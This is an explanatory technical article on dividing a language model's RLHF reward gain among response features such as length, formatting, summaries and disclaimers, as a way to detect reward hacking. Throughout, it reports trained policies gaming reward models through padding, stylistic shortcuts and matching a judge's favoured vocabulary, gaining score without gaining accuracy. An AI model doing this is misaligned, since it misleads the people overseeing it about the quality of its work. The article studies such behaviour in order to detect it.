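# Attributing a policy's gain in reward-model score to individual features, and using the result to detect reward hacking

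## Background: what a reward gain is and why it needs explaining

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common late stage of language model training. People compare pairs of answers, a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer, and the language model is then trained to write answers that score well. Its average score almost always rises, and this rise is called the reward gain. The gain is a single number that can come from more accurate answers, but also from longer answers, extra headings or a little flattery of the user. Attributing the gain means dividing it among features like these. One reason to do this is to detect reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the scoring rather than by doing the task better.

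### From comparisons to a score

Lambert (2025) sets out three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model, called the policy in this setting, against the reward model's scores.

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which an annotator sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer. In their running example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised the user to check the latest sources. The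 annotator preferred the second answer, which is more accurate but also many times longer and more cautious. The label records the preference but not the reason for it. If longer answers win often enough in the data, a model fitted to such labels can end up rewarding length itself.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

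$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, $r$ is a language model whose final output layer has been replaced by one that returns a single number.

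This formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same prediction as scores of −3 and −4, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and a mean score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. Each comparison is also between responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would not change any prediction. Averages over different sets of prompts are therefore not safely comparable, even under the same reward model.

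### Training and selecting against the score

Policy training raises the expected score while charging the policy for moving away from where it began. Liu and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy. The second term, the KL penalty, is $\tau$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A divergence of 6 nats (natural-log units) means that the trained policy gives its own responses, on a geometric average, about 400 times their old probability. The constant $\tau$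 sets the penalty per nat. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts, because the reward model is imperfect and a policy that drifts freely can end up exploiting the model's weaknesses.

Best-of-n sampling raises the reward-model score without any training. It draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) computes how far this moves the output distribution as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats the same expression as an upper bound. The starting policy wrote every response that best-of-n returns, so the gain in score comes entirely from selection.

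### The reward gain

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $\pi_1$ the trained one. The reward gain is the difference between their mean scores on the same prompts, with the reward model held fixed:

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_1(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{y}\big[\pi_1(y\mid x)-\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]\, r(x,y)$$

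The right-hand side makes attribution possible. The prompts and the scoring function are the same for both policies, and any constant in the scores cancels. That leaves the change in how often each response appears, multiplied by its score, so the gain can come only from shifts in what the policy writes.

Suppose that for some prompt the starting policy gives a terse answer (score 0) with probability 0.5, a medium one (score 1) with probability 0.3 and a long one (score 2) with probability 0.2. The mean score is 0.7. Best-of-2 sampling changes the probabilities to 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36, which raises the mean to 1.11. Of the 0.41 gain, 0.09 comes from the medium answer and 0.32 from the long one. The terse answer's probability halves, but this contributes nothing to the gain because its score is 0.

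A real model has too many possible responses to list this way, so the sum has to run over features instead. Features are measurable attributes of a response, such as its length, its number of headers or whether it flatters the user. A feature shift is the change in a feature's average level between the two policies. A feature's contribution is the part of the gain that a method assigns to it, and the remainder is the part that no listed feature accounts for.

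Published work uses the same kind of baseline. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the starting policy's mean score was 0, so any later mean score equals the gain over that policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured gains relative to the mean score of single, unselected responses to each prompt.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and over-optimisation

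The score that the policy trains on is the proxy reward. The gold reward is the score of a stronger evaluator that plays no part in training and stands in for true quality. Over-optimisation is training that continues to raise the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls. (Some authors reserve the word for an actual fall.)

Measuring this with people is expensive, since it takes a great many judgements at every stage of a run. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n. Gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while proxy reward kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold curves fitted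 two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that rise slows and reverses. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2.5$, or about 6 nats, which corresponds to n of roughly 1,400. Past that point, gold reward falls as the proxy reward rises. The three researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they then tested it at n = 60,000.

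Two of their explanations for why the proxy and gold curves diverge matter here. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation partly selects for favourable noise, and the expected gain in gold reward per point of proxy gain equals the gold variance divided by the total variance. If the gold and noise variances are equal, that ratio is one half. Gold reward still rises, but more slowly than the proxy, so a widening gap between the curves does not by itself prove over-optimisation. They attributed the eventual fall in gold reward mostly to the proxy's behaviour outside its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy would keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

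In these experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score the policy reached after moving a given distance from its starting point. Its effect was similar to stopping the run early, though according to the paper this result may be sensitive to training settings. The larger limitation is that the gold standard was a model, so the experiments did not measure any mismatch between labels and what people want.

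The pattern has since appeared well outside that set-up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 study of methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to win rates judged by GPT-4. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as compression. In their account, training reduces many human criteria to one number that retains the traits easiest to measure, and the policy then produces more of those traits because that is easier than reasoning better. They call this feature-level exploitation and consider it the most common form of reward hacking, with verbosity, sycophancy and formatting as typical cases. Length has been documented the longest, and they report that Singhal and colleagues traced a large portion of the gains in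 standard pipelines to it.

Optimising against a compressed objective need not eventually reduce quality, so Wang and colleagues' claim that the decline is a "structural guarantee" is too strong. Wahi points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is numerically wrong everywhere but still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n against it does no harm. He also cites work on selection at inference time in which true reward can rise throughout, fall at once, or fall and then recover, depending on where the proxy's errors lie.

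How far a policy can safely be optimised against a proxy also depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. Aouad and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and n up to 8,192. The best attainable gold gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. Their theory implies that the KL budget should grow roughly as $\log M$, and that increasing it faster risks over-optimisation.

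### Why the score curve is ambiguous

A hypothetical reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and half a point per 100 words. Two policies train against it from the same starting point.

| | Correct answers | Mean length | Mean score | Gain | From correctness | From length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 200 words | 2.0 | – | – | – |
| Policy A | 90% | 240 words | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
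| Policy B | 50% | 400 words | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

A and B could have identical score curves throughout training, even though A has become much better at the task while B writes twice as much and is right exactly as often as before. The last two columns are easy to fill in here because the formula is known. A real reward model is a large neural network with no such formula, so how much each feature affects its score has to be estimated.

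Policies similar to policy B have been reported in the literature. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on legal questions with a hand-built score that counted only citations, legal jargon and words. The score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Mean length went from 107 to 193 words, and accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072. Most of the drop in accuracy came from missing answers, because the text grew until it filled the 256-token limit and the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. A score with no term for correctness is an extreme case, but learned scores can fail almost as badly. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained policies against models that score each step of a mathematical argument and got rewards above 0.9 with accuracy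 below 4%. They attribute 43% of the gain to stylistic shortcuts.

A policy can also get worse while its reward stays flat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose reward stayed at 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The total gain can be zero when some features raise the reward and others lower it by the same amount.

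A rising score does not always deserve suspicion. In the experiments in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward was a judge's probability that an answer is correct, and it was checked against the answer key on all 25,600 samples of a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy over 100 training steps. Distinguishing this case from the others requires some kind of outside check. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) assumes that the training score is bound to rise and is uninformative alone, and its experiments re-score the answers with two judges from other model families.

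An outside check shows whether quality rose, but not what the policy did to raise its score. An attribution has to show which features changed, how much reward each one added, and whether quality rose too. A feature can change without adding reward, as in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, where responses also grew longer but reward did not rise. Policy B's extra words added a full point of reward without improving quality, and reward gained this way is called rent.

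Wahi gives a production case in which all three answers are available. An automatic edit to a system's prompt raised the rate at which a judge approved its rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit changed the system's vocabulary to include the judge's favoured terms, and this match produced the extra approvals. The system's precision at finding actual defects did not change. Few gains are this easy to attribute, because features often change together. Longer answers, for example, often contain more facts.

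## Preparing the measurement: samples, reward scale and the list of features

Attribution starts with responses from both policies, reward-model scores for those responses, and a measurement of every feature in each response. Errors at this stage produce false contributions, whichever method is used to divide the gain among the features.

### Sampling both policies on the same prompts

Both policies should answer the same held-out prompts, which were not used to train the policy or the reward model. A policy may score well on its training prompts because it has learned particular answers. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) divided the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public dataset, into 20,000 for training reward models, 10,000 for reinforcement learning and 1,000 for evaluation.

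The two policies have to answer the same prompts so that the arbitrary constant $c(x)$, which Bradley-Terry scores include for each prompt $x$, cancels out of the gain. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points to every answer to a coding prompt and subtracts 1 from every answer to a chat prompt. These constants average 1 point on an even mix, and 2 points on a mix with three coding prompts for every chat prompt. A policy that had not changed would appear to gain 1 point if it were scored on the first mix and then on the second.

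Real offsets can be large. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six open reward models to score HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores, but about 0% of the variance in the human ratings.

The offset can also distort results when a method pools responses from different prompts, for example to relate score to length. If coding prompts have both longer answers and higher offsets, length will appear to raise the score. Subtracting each prompt's mean score prevents this, but it discards some real information. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used scores to pick the best 30% of responses across many prompts, subtracting the mean score of separate reference responses lowered the helpfulness of the chosen set for all six models. This loss matters when filtering a dataset, but not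 for an attribution, which compares responses to the same prompt.

Sampling settings should match too, and the length limit needs a separate check, because summaries and lists of resources tend to come at the end of an answer, where truncation removes them. On OLMo 3 7B, a public model, Wang, Du and colleagues found that a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 13% of responses after supervised fine-tuning and 41% after preference optimisation. Raising the limit to 3,400 tokens lowered these figures to 5% and 26%. Repetition, resource lists and summaries each became 5 to 6 percentage points more common, while the measured rise in formatting hardly changed.

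### Putting reward models on one scale

A point from one reward model may not equal a point from another, and the per-prompt constants $c(x)$ differ too. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of reward-model ensembles, notes that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own $c(x)$. It therefore adds a small penalty during training on $(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$, where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses. The penalty pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero, which fixes the constant.

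For a reward gain on shared prompts the constants already cancel, so only the unit needs fixing. The remedy is to standardise each model's scores against one reference set of responses:

$$z(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_{\text{ref}}}{s_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and $s_{\text{ref}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that model's scores on the set. For the set, Wang, Du and colleagues pooled their three starting policies' responses to held-out prompts, and scored them with every proxy and gold model.

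Suppose that on the reference set, the proxy's scores have a standard deviation of 4 and the gold model's scores have a standard deviation of 2. In standard deviations, a proxy gain of 4 points is 1.0 and a gold gain of 1.2 points is 0.6, so rent has risen by the difference, 0.4. The reference mean and standard deviation must stay fixed across checkpoints, because standardising each checkpoint on its own responses would set every mean to 0 and erase the gain.

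The units are still only roughly equal, because the reference standard deviation includes variation between prompts. If that variation accounts for 34% of a reward model's variance, the standard deviation among responses to a single prompt is $\sqrt{0.66}\approx 0.81$ of the reference standard deviation. If it accounts for 64%, the figure is 0.60. An improvement of one within-prompt standard deviation would then measure 0.81 on one model and 0.60 on the other, and the difference could be mistaken for rent. Dividing by the within-prompt standard deviation avoids this, but requires several reference responses per prompt.

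### Measuring features and checking the detectors

Some features are simple counts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and paragraphing by the number of line breaks.

Other features need a rule that deletes them from the answer. Wang, Du and colleagues wrote rules for eight behaviours: closing summaries, disclaimers, lists of resources, stock phrases, remarks on the answer's own quality, repeated sentences, restatements of the prompt, and formatting. The rules keep the remaining text word for word, but a false match can delete part of the answer itself. The researchers read 110 rewrites, tightened five rules, read 71 more and then checked the full set of outputs. None of the 10,907 rewrites that removed a summary also removed an answer line. Of the sentences deleted as disclaimers, 87% were disclaimers. The researchers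 also tried a rule for text addressed to the grader, but all 20 matches they inspected were legitimate content.

These checks mostly concern false matches. Missed cases matter as much, especially if they are more common in one policy's responses. Let $s$ be the share of responses with the feature that a detector flags, $f$ the share of responses without the feature that it flags, and $p$ the true frequency of the feature. The measured frequency is $sp+f(1-p)$. If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both policies, the measured shift is the true shift multiplied by $s-f$.

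With $s=0.8$ and $f=0.05$, a true rise in disclaimers from 20% to 40% is measured as a rise from 20% to 35%, a modest understatement. If the trained policy also phrases disclaimers in new ways, and the detector catches only half of all its disclaimers, the measured frequency after training is 23%, and the 20-point rise appears as 3 points. A validation sample therefore has to include responses from both policies, and some that the detector did not flag.

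Features of meaning, such as whether an answer invents facts, usually need a model to judge them. Wang, Du and colleagues had a Gemma 4 model label whether responses fabricated details or followed a user's wrong suggestion. Its first set of labels put wrong answers and refusals to answer in one category, so they split the category before reporting results. A manual check of 50 labels found only one borderline error, but a sample this small cannot rule out a true error rate of around 10%.

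Judges that compare two responses can also favour the response in a particular position. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, two Gemma 4 judges chose the same position both times for 15% and 17% of pairs. Averaging the verdicts over both orders offsets this bias.

### Hand-written lists and discovered ones

Reward from a feature that is not on the list ends up in the attribution's remainder or, if that feature rises together with a listed one, in the listed feature's contribution. For example, if a policy learns during training to add invented statistics and the list contains only length, the reward for the statistics may be attributed to length, because every statistic adds words.

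The prompts also limit what a detector can find. UltraFeedback has few questions about things that do not exist, so no detector for fabrication could have found much with its prompts alone. Wang, Du and colleagues therefore wrote 300 extra questions about nonexistent studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies.

A hand-written list takes little effort to write, and its entries are easy to define and check, but it includes only features its writers already suspected. Searching the data can find others. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second model checked the code against its description and sent faulty code back for repair. Patterns that passed this check also had to be statistically associated with the labels in one part of the data and again in a held-out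 part.

They built the method for text classifiers, but also ran it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. It found patterns of length and formatting in one subset, apologetic refusals in the safety subset, and a teacherly opening in mathematics. In the subset on precise instruction-following, the method kept none of its 95 candidate rules. Either that subset has no surface pattern or its pattern cannot be written as a rule of this kind, and the method cannot distinguish the two cases. The run found patterns in the benchmark's preferences but did not test whether any reward model had learned them.

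Sparse autoencoders, which look for features in a model's internal activations, are another source of candidates.

### Discovery from pairs of equal gold reward

Wang, Du and colleagues looked for what increases reward without improving quality by comparing responses that their gold models scored almost equally but a proxy scored very differently. Rent is standardised proxy reward minus standardised gold reward, so when the gold scores nearly match, nearly all of the difference in proxy reward is a difference in rent.

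The pairs came from best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the researchers searched the 256 samples for each prompt and took the two whose proxy scores differed most, provided their gold scores differed by no more than 0.15 standard deviations. For reinforcement learning, they paired the policy's first and last answers to a prompt if the gold scores were within the same limit and the proxy score had risen. They then kept the prompts in the upper half of proxy differences and required both responses to have at least 30 words. This left 228 pairs, 108 from best-of-n and 120 from reinforcement learning.

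A Gemma 4 judge read each prompt with its two responses. It was instructed to compare their structure, length, tone, how each addressed the user, specific claims, and any statements in a response about its own quality. It listed the features that one response added and those it lacked, one per line, without saying which response was better. This produced 2,369 descriptions, about ten per pair.

The researchers turned each description into an embedding, a vector that places texts of similar meaning close together, and grouped the vectors by k-means clustering. They tried 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 clusters and chose 25 by silhouette score, which measures how much closer items lie to their own cluster than to the next one. Six categories had a clear direction:

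| Category | Pairs in which it appeared | Share of descriptions in which the high-rent response added it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary at the end | 29% | 91% |
| Formatting that shows structure | 36% | 80% |
| Pointers to outside resources | 25% | 76% |
| Key points in bullets | 36% | 71% |
| Notes on the model's knowledge cutoff | 11% | 61% |
| Disclaimers or caveats | 27% | 60% |

A category unrelated to rent would be near 50% in the last column, so the evidence is much weaker for disclaimers than for summaries. Self-praise was rare, and no text was addressed to the grader. The researchers added three of the eight rules described above because of this exercise, before they had calculated any contribution.

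An earlier pilot did not match the pairs on gold reward, and its clusters mostly described differences in quality. The proxies used in reinforcement learning correlated with gold reward at about 0.71, so when two responses have very different proxy scores, one is often better. The judge then describes correctness and completeness, which are good reasons for a higher score. Short-answer tasks also dominated the pilot's clusters, and the 30-word minimum removes many of those tasks.

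Matching cannot reveal a feature that the gold models over-reward as much as the proxy does, because that feature opens no gap between their scores. The table also doesn't show how much each feature raised the score. A response that gained bullet points often gained a summary too, and a list of differences can't separate their effects.

### Filtering explanations by experiment

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose features instead of choosing them from a fixed list. The language model reads a prompt and two responses, one scored higher than the other, and writes short descriptions of behaviours that might explain the difference. The paper then checks each proposed feature against the reward model.

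Training began with 4,825 explanations written by GPT-4o. The explainer then produced several candidate explanations for each of 4,000 new pairs, and another model tested each candidate by editing the responses. It added the behaviour described in the explanation to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score if the explanation was correct, and removed it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. Explanations that passed both tests became preferred examples for a further round of training, and those that failed became rejected ones.

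On unseen pairs, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer's size. The pass rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o's proposals and 19% to 23% for an earlier method that picks from predefined attributes. The tests count only the direction of a change, so edits that moved scores up or down at random would pass both about a quarter of the time.

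Passing does not prove that the explanation names the right feature either. One proposed explanation was that the reward model prefers a direct answer before any context. In one example, the question was why cattle can fly, and the weaker response gave a muddled account of wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the front raised the score from 0.30 to 3.03. This edit put the answer first, but it also supplied a clear and correct answer where there had been none.

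To find patterns across prompts, He and colleagues ran the explainer on 100 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and merged its explanations into 15 general preferences. Some seemed to reflect real quality, such as answering the question directly or breaking a procedure into steps. Others were more doubtful, such as stating a confidence percentage or adding length with little new information.

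For suspected reward hacking, they applied a stricter filter to 50 pairs. An explanation had to pass both edits and come from a pair where the reward model's preference differed from the human one. Six patterns remained: padding, polished and prestigious wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive wording, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. Like gold matching in the rent study, the second condition excludes cases where the higher score may simply reflect a better answer.

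Fine-tuning RM-Mistral-7B on examples that penalised these patterns raised its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, from 70.2 to 78.7. But an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of that improvement did not depend on the discovered features. On a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data added 5.5 points and ordinary data added 1.1, so most of the improvement there did depend on them.

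He and colleagues explained a reward model's choices between existing responses, so their list may include patterns that a given policy never adopted. Running the explainer on pairs of answers to the same prompts, one from the starting policy and one from the trained policy, would make the list more relevant to attributing that policy's reward gain.

### Uncertainty over prompts and training seeds

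A different sample of prompts would give somewhat different contributions. The bootstrap estimates this variation by drawing many random samples of prompts from the evaluation set, with replacement, and repeating the whole calculation on each sample. Both policies' responses to a prompt must stay together, because treating them as independent would reintroduce differences between prompts as noise.

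Training is also random, so two runs that differ only in their seed, the number that sets the random choices, can produce policies that behave differently. Reward models vary as well, and retraining one configuration changed which response scored higher in 15% to 19% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore used a crossed bootstrap, in which each of 2,000 rounds drew prompts and, independently, reward-model training seeds. Each round used the same draw for every condition compared.

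Such intervals are rough when there are few seeds. Wang, Du and colleagues trained three policies for each combination of policy and proxy, and three seeds allow only ten distinct resamples. Intervals over prompts alone would be narrower, but they would describe one trained policy, not the training method.

Dividing a contribution by the total gain also gives an unreliable share when the gain is small. Suppose length contributes 0.10 standard deviations, give or take 0.05. If the total gain is 1.0, with the same error, length's share is between roughly 5% and 16%. If the gain is only 0.15, again with the same error, the share could be between 25% and 150%. If the gain might be zero, the share has no useful meaning.

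For this reason, Wang, Du and colleagues required a proxy gain of at least 0.25 standard deviations before calculating the share of it that gold reward did not match. To estimate this share between two checkpoints, they interpolated the proxy and gold gains separately and then divided, because early in training the proxy gain at one of the checkpoints could be below the threshold. When a gain is small, contributions in reward units are safer to report than percentages.

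## Splitting the gain statistically: matched groups and regression

The first family of methods uses only the scored responses from both policies, so it needs no new experiment. An analyst sorts the responses into groups of similar ones, such as short and long. The trained policy can raise the average score by writing more of the kind of response that scores well, or by writing responses that score better than the starting policy's within the same group.

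### The two-part split

Let $w_k^0$ and $w_k^1$ be the shares of the starting and trained policies' responses that fall in group $k$, and let $m_k^0$ and $m_k^1$ be the mean scores of those responses. The reward gain is then

$$G=\sum_k w_k^1 m_k^1-\sum_k w_k^0 m_k^0=\underbrace{\sum_k (w_k^1-w_k^0)\,\frac{m_k^0+m_k^1}{2}}_{\text{shift between groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{w_k^0+w_k^1}{2}\,(m_k^1-m_k^0)}_{\text{change within groups}}$$

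Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the products that mix one policy's shares with the other's scores cancel.

Suppose training turns a policy that writes 80% short responses into one that writes 80% long ones, and scores in both groups rise by 0.1:

| | Share before | Share after | Mean score before | Mean score after | Shift between groups | Change within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
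| Short | 80% | 20% | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Long | 20% | 80% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The move to long responses accounts for 0.60 of the 0.70 gain, and higher scores within the groups account for the other 0.10. Only the total of the shift column is meaningful, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would change the two shift entries to −6.03 and 6.63 but leave their sum at 0.60.

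The formula comes from demography. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace it to a 1955 paper by the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa. She wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their make-up, such as age, and how much came from different death rates among similar people. In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a regression version for wage gaps, without knowing of her work. Researchers have since applied the idea to scores given to texts. *Content vs. Form* (2026), for example, uses it to divide the gap in writing scores between students from richer and poorer backgrounds into a part due to content and a part due to style.

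One fixed reward model scores both policies and gives identical responses identical scores, so a group's mean score can change only if its responses have changed in some way that the grouping ignores. The within-group part therefore can't reflect unequal scoring of identical responses, whereas in a wage study it can reflect unequal pay for equally qualified people. The responses may be more accurate, have more headings, or even be longer. If "long" covers everything from 300 to 800 words, and the trained policy's long answers average 600 words where the starting policy's averaged 400, some of the reward for length will end up in the within-group part. Narrower groups reduce this amount.

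The shift part has the opposite fault. Long responses often contain more facts, so the 0.60 is the reward associated with longer responses, whether or not the reward model rewards length itself. Differences between prompts can mislead in the same way, unless the analyst first subtracts each prompt's average score over both policies' responses. This subtraction leaves the gain unchanged.

Using the average of the two policies as weights is a convention, and the choice can change the split. Suppose short responses stay at 0.0 and long ones rise from 1.0 to 1.5, with the same change in shares. The gain is 1.0. With the starting policy's scores, the shift towards long responses contributes 0.6 and the within-group part is 0.4. With the trained policy's scores, the shift contributes 0.9 and the within-group part is only 0.1. The averaged formula gives 0.75 and 0.25. Kitagawa also had a three-part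 version, which here gives 0.6 for the shift alone, 0.1 for the better scores alone, and 0.3 for their interaction. The interaction is positive because the policy moved towards the group whose scores improved.

### How much of the gain was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of this split on language models. Earlier researchers had noticed that responses grew longer during RLHF, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual training algorithm at the time. Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: WebGPT, which has human judgements of long answers to open questions; RLCD, which has conversations where a model was prompted to write both the better and the worse replies; and Stack, which has technical answers ranked by upvotes.

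For each setting, they sampled 500 responses from each policy and sorted them by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. They then averaged the change in score within each bucket, weighting each bucket by its total number of responses from both policies. They called the result the non-length reward gain.

| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens, before and after | 100, 230 | 59, 94 | 203, 257 |
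| Reward gain | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2.0% | 27.2% | 53.4% |

On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained among responses of similar length. A larger share remained on Stack, which may be partly because its starting responses were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow. Singhal and colleagues add that technical answers may depend more on features other than length.

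These percentages are rough. The mean scores before and after training, given elsewhere in the paper, imply gains of 0.70, 1.10 and 0.69. The last of these would put Stack's non-length share nearer 70%, but WebGPT's would still be only about 3%.

The policies changed in this way because the reward models favoured length. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. The preference data favoured length much less, since always picking the longer response would have matched only 55.7% of the WebGPT labels. Singhal and colleagues found that the models learned little from most of the pairs, and that the models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer response. However, a reward model they trained on harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against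 it did not lengthen responses.

They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended on length alone:

$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 120 on RLCD and 250 on Stack. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared the resulting policies with the starting ones. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of its comparisons and the policy trained on the learned reward won 58%. The corresponding figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

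A preference for longer answers can't fully explain the length-only policy's wins, although Singhal and colleagues warn that the annotators may have had one. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy gave a mean length of 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time, while the length-only policy won 56% with a mean of 118. Training on length must therefore have changed something else as well. Removing the KL penalty made the length-only policy's responses longer still, but cut its win rate to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty blocked repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers. The experiment therefore shows that the learned reward added little to a crude rule, but not that length caused the wins.

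More recent work accepts the finding but qualifies it. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) treats the study as the clearest precedent for mistaking length for quality, and notes that controlling for length raised one automatic benchmark's agreement with human rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. It also cites a correction that improved the average benchmark result of 33 reward models by removing the part of a score that length predicts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that this correction assumes true quality is unrelated to length. The problem also occurs with algorithms newer than PPO. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training with GRPO doubled the response length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Training with a modified reward raised its benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with responses of 1,178 tokens, so a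 large improvement does not require longer answers.

### When the two policies barely overlap

The non-length reward gain is the same quantity as the within-group part of the split, provided the two samples are the same size. If the analyst draws $n_0$ and $n_1$ responses from the two policies, the weight on bucket $k$ is

$$\frac{n_0 w_k^0+n_1 w_k^1}{n_0+n_1}$$

which equals $(w_k^0+w_k^1)/2$ when $n_0=n_1$. With unequal samples, the weights lean towards the policy with more responses. In the example where long responses rise from 1.0 to 1.5, drawing three trained responses for every starting one would raise the non-length gain from 0.25 to 0.325, although neither policy had changed.

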